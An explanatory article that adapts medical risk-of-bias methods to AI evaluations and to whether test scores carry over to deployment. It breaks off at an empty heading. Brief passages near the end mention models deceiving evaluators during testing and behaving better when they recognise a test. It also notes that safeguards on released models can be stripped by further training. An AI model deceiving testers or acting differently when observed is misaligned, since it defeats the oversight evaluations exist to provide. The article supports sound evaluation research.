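# Risk-of-bias reports for AI evaluations, and whether test results carry over to deployment

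## What a test score claims, and how medicine judges such claims

A risk-of-bias report is a structured written judgement of whether and why a research result may be systematically wrong. Medical reviewers have had a standard form for such reports on clinical trials since 2008. The same kind of report can work for AI evaluations. In an AI evaluation, a system responds to a fixed set of items (the test set), and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides how to count each response. The outcome is usually one number, which is a pass rate if the grader counts successes and a misbehaviour rate if it counts a defined undesired behaviour, such as lying to the user.

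Developers publish test scores in sentences like "the model passes 80% of the tasks". Literally, this means that a certain version of the software ran on, say, 500 tasks and the grader accepted 400 of the responses. Nearly all readers infer more than this. They infer that 80% is the right number for this test, meaning that the model really did solve about 400 of the tasks. They also infer that the number holds in use, so that a programmer who gives the model ten jobs can expect it to do about eight of them correctly.

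Either inference can fail without the other. If 30 of the 400 accepted programs are faulty and the grader missed the faults, the correct test score is 370 out of 500, or 74%. If the grader made no mistakes, but every task was a short repair in a popular programming language, while the programmers who use the model mostly want new features in old, badly documented code, then 80% is correct for the test but a poor forecast of how often the model will succeed for those programmers.

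### Why reviewers judge bias instead of scoring quality

Doctors face the same pair of inferences when they read a trial, and medicine has developed procedures for making them, mostly around the systematic review. Reviewers fix a research question and the rules for which studies count, try to find every study that fits, and draw their conclusions from the whole set. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) explains that this strictness guards against bias in how people search for and select research. Reviewers therefore write down their methods in a protocol, as far as possible before they know what the studies found. The chapter is part of the handbook of Cochrane, the organisation that pioneered the method, and Cochrane refuses to publish a review by a single person.

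Even when reviewers have collected every study, pooling flawed trials can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer, so they have to decide how far to believe each one. Many used to score each paper's quality. A 1995 survey found 25 scales and nine checklists for randomised trials (trials that assign patients to treatments by chance), with three to 57 items each. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, strongly advise against summary scores. A total requires a weight for each item, and nobody can justify the weights. Many items also have little to do with whether the result is true. A team can obtain ethical approval, calculate its sample size in advance and follow every reporting guideline, and still get a biased answer. In trials of surgery, surgeons often cannot hide from patients which operation they had. It would be unfair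 to call such a trial low in quality, but the patients' knowledge may still distort the result.

A trial can score well on a quality scale and still be biased. One widely used scale for pain trials gives much weight to reporting but leaves out allocation concealment, which means keeping recruiting staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. A 1995 study of trials in pregnancy and childbirth found exaggerated treatment effects where concealment was inadequate or poorly reported. Similarly, an AI paper could score well on a points system for releasing code, including error bars and listing its limitations frankly, even if the answers to its test items were in the model's training data.

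Reviewers refer to the *risk* of bias because they can rarely measure the bias itself. A flawed study may happen to give the right answer, and the same flaw may push one result up and another down. Reviewers also judge each result rather than the study as a whole, as Cochrane (2022) states outright in its training slides. In a trial where everyone knows who got the drug, that knowledge can easily affect pain ratings but can hardly change the number of deaths, so the two results need separate judgements even though they come from the same patients. The same applies to two numbers in one model report if a program checked the coding answers and another model classified conversations as deceptive.

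### RoB 2

Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, which Sterne, Savović and colleagues published in 2019 to replace the 2008 version. It has five domains, each covering one way bias can get into a result. Assessors must use all five and may not add others.

| Domain | What the assessor looks for | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A sequence that was not random or that staff could foresee; suspicious differences between the groups at the start | 3 |
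| Deviations from intended interventions | Departures from the planned treatment that arose because of the trial itself; an unsuitable analysis of who got what | 7 |
| Missing outcome data | Patients with no recorded outcome, where the gap may depend on what the outcome was | 4 |
| Measurement of the outcome | An unsuitable measure; raters whose knowledge of the treatment could sway them | 5 |
| Selection of the reported result | Authors who chose the number, after seeing the results, from several measurements or analyses | 3 |

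The five domains do not include a trial's funding source, although studies have linked funding to trial results. Sterne and colleagues left it out because a sponsor's interest can distort a result only through something people do, such as choosing a favourable analysis, and the domains already cover those acts. Cochrane advises its reviewers to look at conflicts of interest separately.

An assessor begins by writing down the exact numerical result and the effect the review team wants it to estimate. In a trial of a screening programme, for example, a health ministry wants to know the effect of offering screening, including to people who never turn up, while a patient wants to know the effect of being screened. Because people who attend differ from people who stay away, data that soundly answer the ministry's question can still give the patient a biased answer. The question counts in the table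 are for assessing the ministry's type of effect.

The assessor then answers the signalling questions, which are reasonably factual questions about what happened in the trial. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same consequences, but assessors use "yes" when they have firm evidence and "probably yes" when they have made a judgement. They use "no information" when they can't make even a reasonable guess. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial but the short journal article omits how it generated the random sequence, Sterne and colleagues would expect the assessor to answer "probably yes" when asked whether the sequence was random.

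A trial of surgery for slipped discs, described in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), shows how the questions work together. The surgeon knew who had had the operation and rated the patients' outcomes on a crude scale. In the measurement domain, an assessor would first ask whether the scale was an inappropriate measure, and the trial might already fail on that question. If it didn't, the assessor would ask whether measurement could have differed between the groups, then whether the surgeon knew the treatment, whether that knowledge could have influenced the rating, and whether it likely did. The last question separates moderate worry from serious worry, and it seems hard to answer "no" for a surgeon rating the success of surgery.

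An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement for the domain: low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk of bias. Assessors may override the proposal if they give reasons. The judgement covers only material bias, meaning bias likely to have a notable effect on the result.

The overall judgement is at least as severe as the judgement for the worst domain. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are, and one domain at high risk puts the whole result at high risk. Several domains with "some concerns" can also add up to high risk if together they substantially lower confidence in the result. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, conclude that "high" has to mean the same thing in every domain, so before choosing it, assessors should ask whether the problem is serious enough to put the whole result at high risk by itself. The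 rule makes sense because strength in one domain does not correct bias in another. For example, if a trial lost the patients who were doing badly, perfect randomisation would not recover their missing outcomes.

The rule is also demanding. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) collected RoB 2 assessments of 521 trials in child health. Of these, 450 were at low risk of bias from missing data and 234 were at low risk from randomisation, but only 64 were at low risk overall. Another 301 raised some concerns, and 156 were at high risk. Sterne and colleagues had hoped that low risk would be "readily achievable" for a randomised trial, but it was not in this sample, which includes trial reports from as far back as 1991.

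Reviewers still disagree when they use the tool, and assessing one trial report takes a trained reviewer half an hour or more. When two of Chintalapati's annotators independently assessed the same 20 reports, their agreement on the signalling questions had a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both had a language model suggesting answers, so the figure doesn't measure human judgement alone, but it fits earlier findings for experienced raters. Cochrane requires at least two people to assess each study independently, settle disagreements by a procedure they fix in advance, and justify every judgement in writing.

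### Bias, imprecision, poor reporting and poor applicability

People often run together four different complaints about a result. They call for different remedies, so it pays to keep them apart.

Risk of bias in an AI evaluation is the potential for systematic error in the reported result because of how the evaluation was designed, run, graded or reported. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for medical prediction models, defines bias to include errors in either direction. A grader that runs only a few checks on each program will accept some broken ones and raise the pass rate, while one that accepts only the exact string "0.5" will reject "1/2" and lower it. These errors remain however many times the team repeats the evaluation with the same grader.

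Imprecision is random error. Results from repeated tests scatter around the right answer, and they scatter more widely when the test is small. For a pass rate p on n items, if the items are independent draws from some larger pool, a rough 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that passes 40 of 50 tasks has a pass rate of 80%, with an interval from about 69% to 91%. With 4,000 passes out of 5,000, the interval shrinks to about 79% to 81%. Adding items reduces imprecision but not bias, so using the broken grader from the last paragraph on 5,000 tasks would produce a narrow interval around a wrong pass rate.

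Reporting quality is how completely and clearly authors describe what they did. If a model report gives a pass rate but omits how many attempts the model had at each task, the reporting is poor, though the team may have done everything properly. Authors can also describe a serious flaw clearly, so good reporting doesn't mean the study was sound. RoB 2 treats missing information differently depending on the purpose of the question. If a question is about signs of a problem, "no information" counts as no sign of one, but if it is about something any report should contain, such as how many patients dropped out, missing information is a reason for concern.

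Assessors can ask researchers for information missing from a report, but the wording of the question matters. Higgins, Altman and Sterne cite a survey of 104 trialists in which 43% said, when asked directly, that the data analysts in their double-blind trials did not know who had received which treatment. Only 3% of the corresponding articles had reported this, and the three editors doubt that the 43% figure is accurate. They recommend open questions. For an AI evaluation, "How did you decide which runs to count?" will probably get a more useful answer than "Did you count all the runs?"

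Applicability is how well the tasks, users, system and outcome of an evaluation match those the reader wants to know about. A carefully built and graded test of medical advice in English has poor applicability for a clinic whose patients write in Hindi. Reviewers of medical evidence who use GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is, call this problem "indirectness" and judge it separately from risk of bias. Schünemann and colleagues give examples that have parallels in AI evaluation. Trials may have taken place only in specialist centres with highly trained staff, much as a model's developers may test it with prompts they have spent weeks refining. Trials may also have measured a surrogate outcome instead of the one patients care about, as a coding test measures whether a program passes automatic checks and not whether a maintainer would accept it.

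Researchers also distinguish three kinds of validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a study answers its own question without bias. External validity is the degree to which that answer holds for other people, tasks and settings. Construct validity, which comes from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is named after, such as whether a high score on multiple-choice medical questions reflects skill in diagnosis.

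### Why a flawless evaluation can still mislead

Sterne and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. The definition does not cover whether a trial's patients resemble other patients. A trial can therefore be rated "low risk" in all five domains even if its results do not apply to patients it did not enrol, which is why GRADE assesses indirectness separately.

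*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022) notes that new machine learning methods often do worse than expected even on datasets similar to the benchmarks in their own papers. Deployment conditions usually differ from those benchmarks more than the similar datasets do.

A test score can be accurate for the test set and still be far from the success rate users see, because their mix of tasks may be different. Suppose that a model completes 95% of short coding tasks and 20% of long ones, and that 80% of the test tasks are short. Its pass rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. If only 30% of users' tasks are short, its success rate on those tasks is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5%. The difference in task mix can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model that completes 80% of short tasks and 60% of long ones scores lower than the first on the test, at 76%,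 but completes 66% of users' tasks.

Trial results have some protection against changes in population that a pass rate lacks, because trials compare two groups, and epidemiologists have found that relative effects tend to be more stable across populations than absolute ones. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a treatment that cuts risk by a quarter. It would reduce an 80% risk to 60% and a 20% risk to 15%, so a doctor who knows the relative effect can apply it to patients whose starting risk differs from that of the trial's patients. A lone pass rate has no comparison group. It resembles the starting risk, which reviewers expect to change with the population, so a report on an AI evaluation needs to give applicability at least as much attention as bias.

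## Stating the claim that the result is meant to support

An assessor cannot judge whether a test result applies to a deployment without knowing which deployment. The first step is therefore to write the target claim, the exact statement about deployment that readers want the result to support. Assessors should write it before they read the score, for the same reason that Cochrane's reviewers write a protocol before they know what the studies found. Otherwise they will be tempted to broaden the claim after seeing a score of 92%, or to limit it to the tasks that went well after seeing 55%.

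The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, similarly advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they build or run anything. Its *Best Practice* (2026) adds that a precise definition of what a test measures limits the claims anyone can make from the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also puts specifying the evaluation's purpose first in the draft guide it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). If a developer has published a score without such a definition, the assessor can work out the claim from a decision that a reader faces, such as whether to buy the system.

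### The parts of a target claim

A target claim names the system, the kinds of task, the users, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Suppose a software company advertises that "our assistant resolves 90% of customer queries", and an online furniture shop is thinking of buying the assistant.

A model's name does not identify the system. The shop would run one version of the assistant, which can look up orders and issue refunds of up to £50, with the vendor's standard safety filters switched on. If the vendor ran its tests without the refund tool, it tested a different system. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, uses "model" to cover versions with different tools and safeguards, but in comparisons it uses the word for a single version. According to the International Network, different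 hosting companies may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

"Customer queries" could mean anything from questions about opening hours to disputed refunds. The shop wants the assistant to handle late deliveries, returns and damaged goods, and will keep sending legal complaints to its staff. The users are the shop's customers, who write in English or Polish, often from a phone. They tend to leave out the order number, which a vendor's employee will probably include when making up test messages.

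The outcome needs the most care, because "resolves" might mean only that the chat ended, and customers who give up also end the chat. The shop decides to count a chat as resolved if the customer gets the remedy that the shop's policy prescribes and does not write again about the same problem within seven days. For comparison, it takes its current staff, who manage this in 84% of such chats. It also sets a period, since the vendor may replace the model and customers ask different things at Christmas. The finished claim reads:

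> From January to June 2027, version 3.1 of the assistant will resolve at least 90% of chats in English or Polish from the shop's customers about late deliveries, returns and damaged goods. Current staff resolve 84% of such chats. The assistant will be able to look up orders and give refunds of up to £50, and it will run with standard filters. A chat is resolved if the customer gets the remedy in the shop's policy and does not write again about the problem within seven days.

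This claim may well be false, and the vendor's test may provide little evidence about it. But if the vendor used only English messages and counted every closed chat as a success, the assessor can now see, without knowing the score, that the test doesn't match the claim in its users or its outcome.

### Averages, ceilings and comparisons

The shop's claim is mainly about how often, on average, the system succeeds or misbehaves in use. A government worried about cyberattacks would want to know the most a determined user could get from the system. A buyer choosing between two products wants to know how they compare. A single test rarely serves all three purposes well.

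To support a claim about average performance, the best test set is a representative sample. If the shop draws 500 past chats at random, each kind of request appears about as often in the test as in use, and the pass rate directly estimates the success rate for chats like those. Reweighting can sometimes correct for the wrong mix of requests in a test set. The International Network recommends that a test for a customer-facing application approximate real use in its prompts, style of interaction and difficulty. A set of deliberately hard chats would show the shop where the assistant fails but underestimate how often it succeeds.

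A representative sample is close to useless for estimating a ceiling, the most a model can do. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone seeking help with a weapon, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of containing none. Evaluators therefore choose hard, hazardous tasks and work on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and attempts to draw out what a model can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes the aim as testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

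A model's average success rate can understate what a user can get from it, simply because the user can try many times. Suppose that a model produces a working answer to some hazardous task in 2% of attempts. A casual user who asks once will almost certainly not get a working answer. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of getting at least one. The 87% figure is the relevant one for a patient attacker, though they would still have to recognise the working answer.

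People mostly worry about scores that are too high when a test measures ordinary capabilities, because they may buy a product that doesn't work. For hazardous capabilities, the dangerous error is a score that is too low, because it may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. A score that is too high leads to unnecessary precautions, which take money and time but are easier to undo. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring developers to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of potential misusers. One properly graded success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, unless the evaluators tried about as hard as a real attacker would.

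Comparing two systems requires assumptions even when both take the same test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The descriptive claim is that more patients in the trial survived on the new treatment. The inferential claim is that it would also keep more patients alive in the wider population, which requires a suitable sample. The evaluative claim is that the new treatment is superior, which depends on whether survival is the right measure, given side effects and perhaps cost. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be invalid, yet Chouldechova and colleagues find that similar mismatches are common when researchers compare how often attacks on AI systems succeed.

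Even when the quantities match, grader error can make equal systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both respond harmfully to half of the attacks, and the grader is right about 80% of each system's responses. For A, the grader catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the expected measured misbehaviour rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. For B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected measured rate is 60% and B appears much less safe. They recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system.

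A comparison should also state which pool of questions it covers. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed questions but not for the wider pool, because the estimate for the wider pool includes uncertainty about which questions were included in the benchmark.

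Regulators already rely on comparisons between models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This compares the most each model can do, so weak elicitation of the new model would make it look safer. The code partly guards against this by also requiring a wide safety margin for measurement error and no known differences between the models that could materially raise the risk.

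### Matching the evidence to the claim

Once the claim is written down, the assessor can work out what evidence it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start by asking whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can observe directly, or a construct, which they can't. For example, accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it is from what the test measured.

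Salaudeen and colleagues use as their main example GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. The narrowest claim is that a model can answer questions of this type. This requires evidence that the set covers those subjects well and, if questions will come in other settings or formats, that the results carry over. A broader claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general. This requires evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on that wider range of questions, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no test of this in the GPQA paper. The broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability, also requires evidence that GPQA measures reasoning rather than knowledge or memory, and they found it unclear whether GPQA does this.

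They don't conclude that GPQA is a bad test. A score can support a narrow claim without supporting a broad one, and an assessor who finds a claim too broad can rewrite it. NIST has also observed that claims about capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. The furniture shop avoided much of this difficulty by choosing an outcome it can count. If it had written that the assistant "understands customers", it would have needed a theory of understanding as well as a test.

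*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for this matching, called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in the card once, with facts about how they built the benchmark. Anyone considering a deployment then adds a column on whether each assumption holds there. Task assumptions are about whether the test conversations resemble real ones, which people can check by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about whether what the grader counts tracks the outcome that ultimately matters, and checking them requires data on what people do afterwards. The table condenses the paper's card for a test of medical advice, with patients as the intended users.

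| Question on the card | Assumption | The benchmark | Holds for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Experienced physicians | No, patients write their own |
| Do examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partially, patients may leave things out |
| One message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No, patients go back and forth |
| Does the model's answer count as the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
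| What does the grader count? | Outcome | Correct diagnosis or treatment choice | No, the result depends on what patients do with the answer |

A team can use the distinction to decide where to spend its money. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers for general readers, describes a hypothetical model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis for a patient who ignores the advice. More realistic test questions would not reveal that failure.

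Raman and colleagues also estimated how much each assumption mattered in one study, where accuracy at identifying medical conditions fell from 95% for models alone to 34% for people using them. They attribute 12 points of the drop to patients' wording, 19 to conversation and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions. The last figure comes from subtraction, so it includes the effect of any other difference between the test and the study. The split between the first two depends on which one the analyst changes first. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve deployment decisions. The right-hand column is still an easy way to compare a benchmark with a target claim.

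### Observed rates and probabilities

The wording of the result matters as much as the wording of the claim. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Some benchmark authors call this share the probability of unsafe behaviour. A reader may then take a 5% failure rate on a set of hostile prompts to mean that one in 20 ordinary conversations goes wrong. Yu and colleagues recommend terms like "empirical rate" or "observed frequency". An assessor can write "observed rate" and name the test set.

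Multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are of that kind gives a closer estimate of real exposure. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones on one benchmark. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the two categories made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. That gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused hateful request in 15,000. The model failed to refuse hateful requests about twice as often as self-harm requests on the benchmark, but in estimated use, unrefused hateful requests are about six times as common.

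These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests in the same category. They also describe WildChat users, who may differ from the users in the target claim. Not every request the model accepts leads to a harmful answer. An assessor should call a figure a probability of harm in use only after addressing such gaps, and should otherwise call it an "observed rate".

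### Models with many populations

A report on a general-purpose model can name several target populations and judge the result separately for each. Developers may object that they cannot name a target population, because the same model writes code for one person and explains a blood test to another. Raman and colleagues treat this variety as a reason to write assumptions down, since people who use one model for very different tasks are unlikely to share the same unstated ones. *Uplifting Human Decision Making in AI Evaluation by Automating Benchmark Validity Analysis* (2026) describes a method that assesses a benchmark for a particular use and population. The researchers applied it to 24 combinations of benchmark, use and population across five regions of the world. NIST likewise proposes building assessments around each organisation's own objectives, because uses of AI vary so much.

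The reply is sound, but no list of populations will be complete, and a developer who picks the list after seeing the results can leave out inconvenient populations. It is better to fix the list in advance and to include both the largest groups of users and the people whom errors could hurt most. The judgements may then differ between groups. For example, a result may apply to professional programmers but not to patients, and averaging the judgements would hide whether it applies to each group. A developer who names no population can still publish an observed rate, but it will describe only the test set.

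## Choosing the domains and the instrument

Once the target claim is written down, an assessor needs a list of the ways the score could mislead readers about it. Without one, assessors tend to find the flaws they already know. For example, a statistician checks the sample size, and a programmer looks for bugs in the grader. A risk-of-bias instrument sets the list before anyone reads the evaluation, divides that list into domains and supplies questions for each.

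Cochrane's RoB 2 deals with trials that compare groups of patients, so nobody can apply it unchanged to a test score. Researchers have published instruments for work closer to AI evaluation, but none would be enough for the furniture shop's assistant, which looks up orders, chats with the public and might be graded by another model.

### Instruments that judge bias

PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is for medical prediction models, such as one that estimates a person's chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Its four domains are participants and data sources, predictors (the facts the model uses, such as age), outcome, and analysis. An assessor answers 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it.

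Moons and colleagues use the questions about development to judge its quality and the questions about evaluation to judge risk of bias, because only in the evaluation can a reported figure misstate the model's true performance. A badly built model can still have an evaluation with a low risk of bias, if the evaluation accurately shows how poorly the model performs. Someone assessing an AI evaluation needs only the evaluation questions. How a company trained its model matters only if the training affects the test, as when the training data contain the test items.

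Assessors using PROBAST+AI also rate applicability separately from bias, in every domain except analysis. Two hospitals with different patients should therefore reach the same judgement on bias but may differ on applicability. This separation is the feature most worth copying, because general-purpose models have many kinds of users.

Moons and colleagues developed the questions through a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposed items separately, see how the group rated them and then rate again. They started from the tool's 2019 version and a list of 26 candidate questions. In three rounds between 2021 and 2023, 95, 144 and 131 people responded, and an item needed the support of at least 80% of them. A meeting of 26 people then settled the remaining disputes. This process is good evidence that specialists think the questions matter, but it doesn't show that results which fail on those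 questions are wrong more often.

PROBAST+AI is limited by its focus on prediction models, which take a fixed set of facts and return a probability. A chatbot takes free text, may use tools and can answer differently each time, but PROBAST+AI has no questions about prompts or the number of attempts. It does have a question about data leakage, which happens when evaluation data get into development, but that question is about developers who split one dataset into a training part and a test part. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include test items even if no one has split a dataset.

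*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers studies in which people grade a language model's free-text answers to medical questions. Its instrument, AQAT:RoB, has five domains: the questions, the reference answers, the model's answers, the evaluators and the outcomes. Many of the nine subdomains within these concern practices that would also matter outside medicine. For example, researchers may correct patients' spelling or split a rambling message into separate questions before giving it to the model, which can make its answers score higher than those patients would get in practice. They may generate several answers and grade only the best. They may ask doctors how empathetic an answer is, though patients might feel differently. Graders who aren't told which answers came from a model may still recognise its style, so the tool's guidance recommends checking whether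 they could.

The team drafted a list of 12 possible sources of bias from reviews of published studies and older instruments, including RoB 2. A panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and two patient partners, then rated each item. An item stayed on the list unless more than half the panel thought it unlikely to cause bias, and all 12 stayed. This requirement was much easier to meet than the 80% support that PROBAST+AI required. At a later meeting, the panel had to agree unanimously on each item's wording.

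After peer review, the panel voted to reclassify two domains, reporting and conflicts of interest, as additional considerations, because neither is itself a way that bias arises. Cochrane's developers left funding out of RoB 2 for much the same reason.

AQAT:RoB has gaps for anyone who wants to use it elsewhere. It mentions contamination only in the guidance on where questions came from, and it places missing responses among the additional considerations. It has no domain for tools or computing budget. It also combines bias with applicability in a single rating, because an assessor judges the questions against the study's intended use. A single rating cannot show, for example, that a score on medical exam questions may be sound evidence about a tutor for medical students but poor evidence about a chatbot for patients.

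By contrast, *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) uses an instrument for comparisons between systems, SRB-6, to review whether language models can replace machine learning models built for a particular kind of data. Three of the instrument's six domains are about fairness: whether the rival system was strong, whether both systems had the same information, and whether their computing and data budgets were similar. The other three are contamination, whether the metric measures the property the researchers claim to test, and whether anyone other than a method's inventors evaluated it.

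Rezaee rated 43 studies on all six domains, for a total of 258 ratings. Of these, 82 were low risk, 34 were high risk and 142 (55%) were unclear. Ratings were unclear for 88% of the studies on contamination and 86% on budgets. Rezaee stresses that "unclear" describes what a study reported, not how good it was.

The criteria account for part of this pattern. A study could be rated at high risk from contamination only if a later audit had found some, so an unaudited study that ignored the problem was rated "unclear". But no study was unclear on independence, because readers can see who wrote a paper. Without that domain, 142 of 215 ratings (66%) were unclear. Rezaee also chose some of the domains after seeing which problems mattered in the evidence, and the percentages reflect one person's ratings of one literature. Even so, they suggest that assessors of AI evaluations will often find no information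 in the report on which to base a rating, and will need to ask the evaluators.

### Aids that improve reporting or conduct

A larger group of documents helps people describe evaluations or run them well, but these documents don't judge whether a particular result is sound. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), is the most developed of the reporting aids. It combines information about benchmarks, models and individual test runs in one public record and shows which details are missing. The cards don't rate evaluations, and the paper describes its completeness measure as capturing "adequacy not rigor", so an evaluation with a broken grader could have a complete card.

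They applied the cards to about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting that others would need to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the only settings required were the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's responses are. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. However, only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching entry in the source that supplied most of that documentation, so the low median partly reflects gaps in the source, not only omissions by the benchmarks' designers.

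The missing fields on the cards show assessors which signalling questions will end in "no information". Assessors can also use the cards to compare results from different organisations, but Reuel and colleagues found that only 1.8% of pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5%. Such a difference is a reason to look for a change of set-up or an error, although the 5% threshold does not account for chance.

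Yu and colleagues provide a checklist with guiding questions for people who design safety benchmarks. Among other things, they recommend stating which risks a benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed specified the risks they covered. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. An assessor can turn such points into questions, but the checklist doesn't include a threshold for how bad an answer must be before readers should distrust the score.

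*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institute RAND, covers benchmarks and human uplift studies for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task. The paper groups its suggestions by stage (design, implementation, execution and documentation). They are meant to improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation is reproducible if others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

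An earlier RAND working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), gives examples of what these aims involve. It lists evidence against contamination under internal validity. Under external validity, it lists expert help with the design and a record of how the test environment differs from the real one. The paper also criticises Meta's safety tests of Llama 3. These measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards with a little further training. The refusal rate may have been accurate for the model as Meta released it, but it was weak evidence about what people could get from a modified copy.

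The European Union's code turns some of these aims into commitments. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) are the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in its outline of a company safety framework based on the code. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase of the code, developers must also use elicitation methods that minimise deception by the model during testing and match the context in which they expect people to use it.

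The code also deals with errors that remain after careful evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their methods, including weak elicitation, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless similarly safe models are already available. These duties apply to developers, so an outsider who has one published score still needs a way to judge it.

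Internal validity corresponds roughly to low risk of bias, and external validity to good applicability. Reproducibility corresponds to neither, since a second laboratory running the same code will also reproduce the grader's errors.

### What carries over from RoB 2

Rezaee argues that clinical instruments do not transfer to comparisons between learning systems, because they assume that the study measures a treatment's effect. This is right about randomisation but too broad otherwise, because evaluators, like trial investigators, lose data, make grading errors and choose which results to publish.

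| RoB 2 domain | Nearest problem in an AI evaluation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Choice of test items | A single score has no groups to balance. Two systems can take exactly the same items, which no pair of patient groups can do. |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Unsuitable prompts, tools, budgets or numbers of attempts | Evaluators control the whole set-up, so the main issue is whether it suits the result they report. |
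| Missing outcome data | Crashes, timeouts and discarded runs | Evaluators can often repeat a run, but a trial cannot replace a lost patient. |
| Measurement of the outcome | Errors by the grader | Evaluators who saved the responses can grade them again. |
| Selection of the reported result | Choosing among prompts, model versions or benchmarks | Extra runs are often cheap, so there may be far more results to choose from. |

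RoB 2's questions about how staff allocated patients don't apply to a single score, and neither does its distinction between the effect of being offered a treatment and the effect of taking it. Two problems in AI evaluation also have no real counterpart in RoB 2.

One is contamination, where a model can do better on a test because its training data included the answers. A patient in a trial cannot benefit in this way from seeing the outcome data in advance.

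The other is evaluation awareness. Blinding in a trial hides which treatment patients receive, but they still know that they are in a trial. If this changes their behaviour, it may do so by similar amounts in both groups, so much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them. A single misbehaviour rate has no comparison group, so if a model lies less because it recognises a test, the reported figure includes the whole change.

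### The working set of domains

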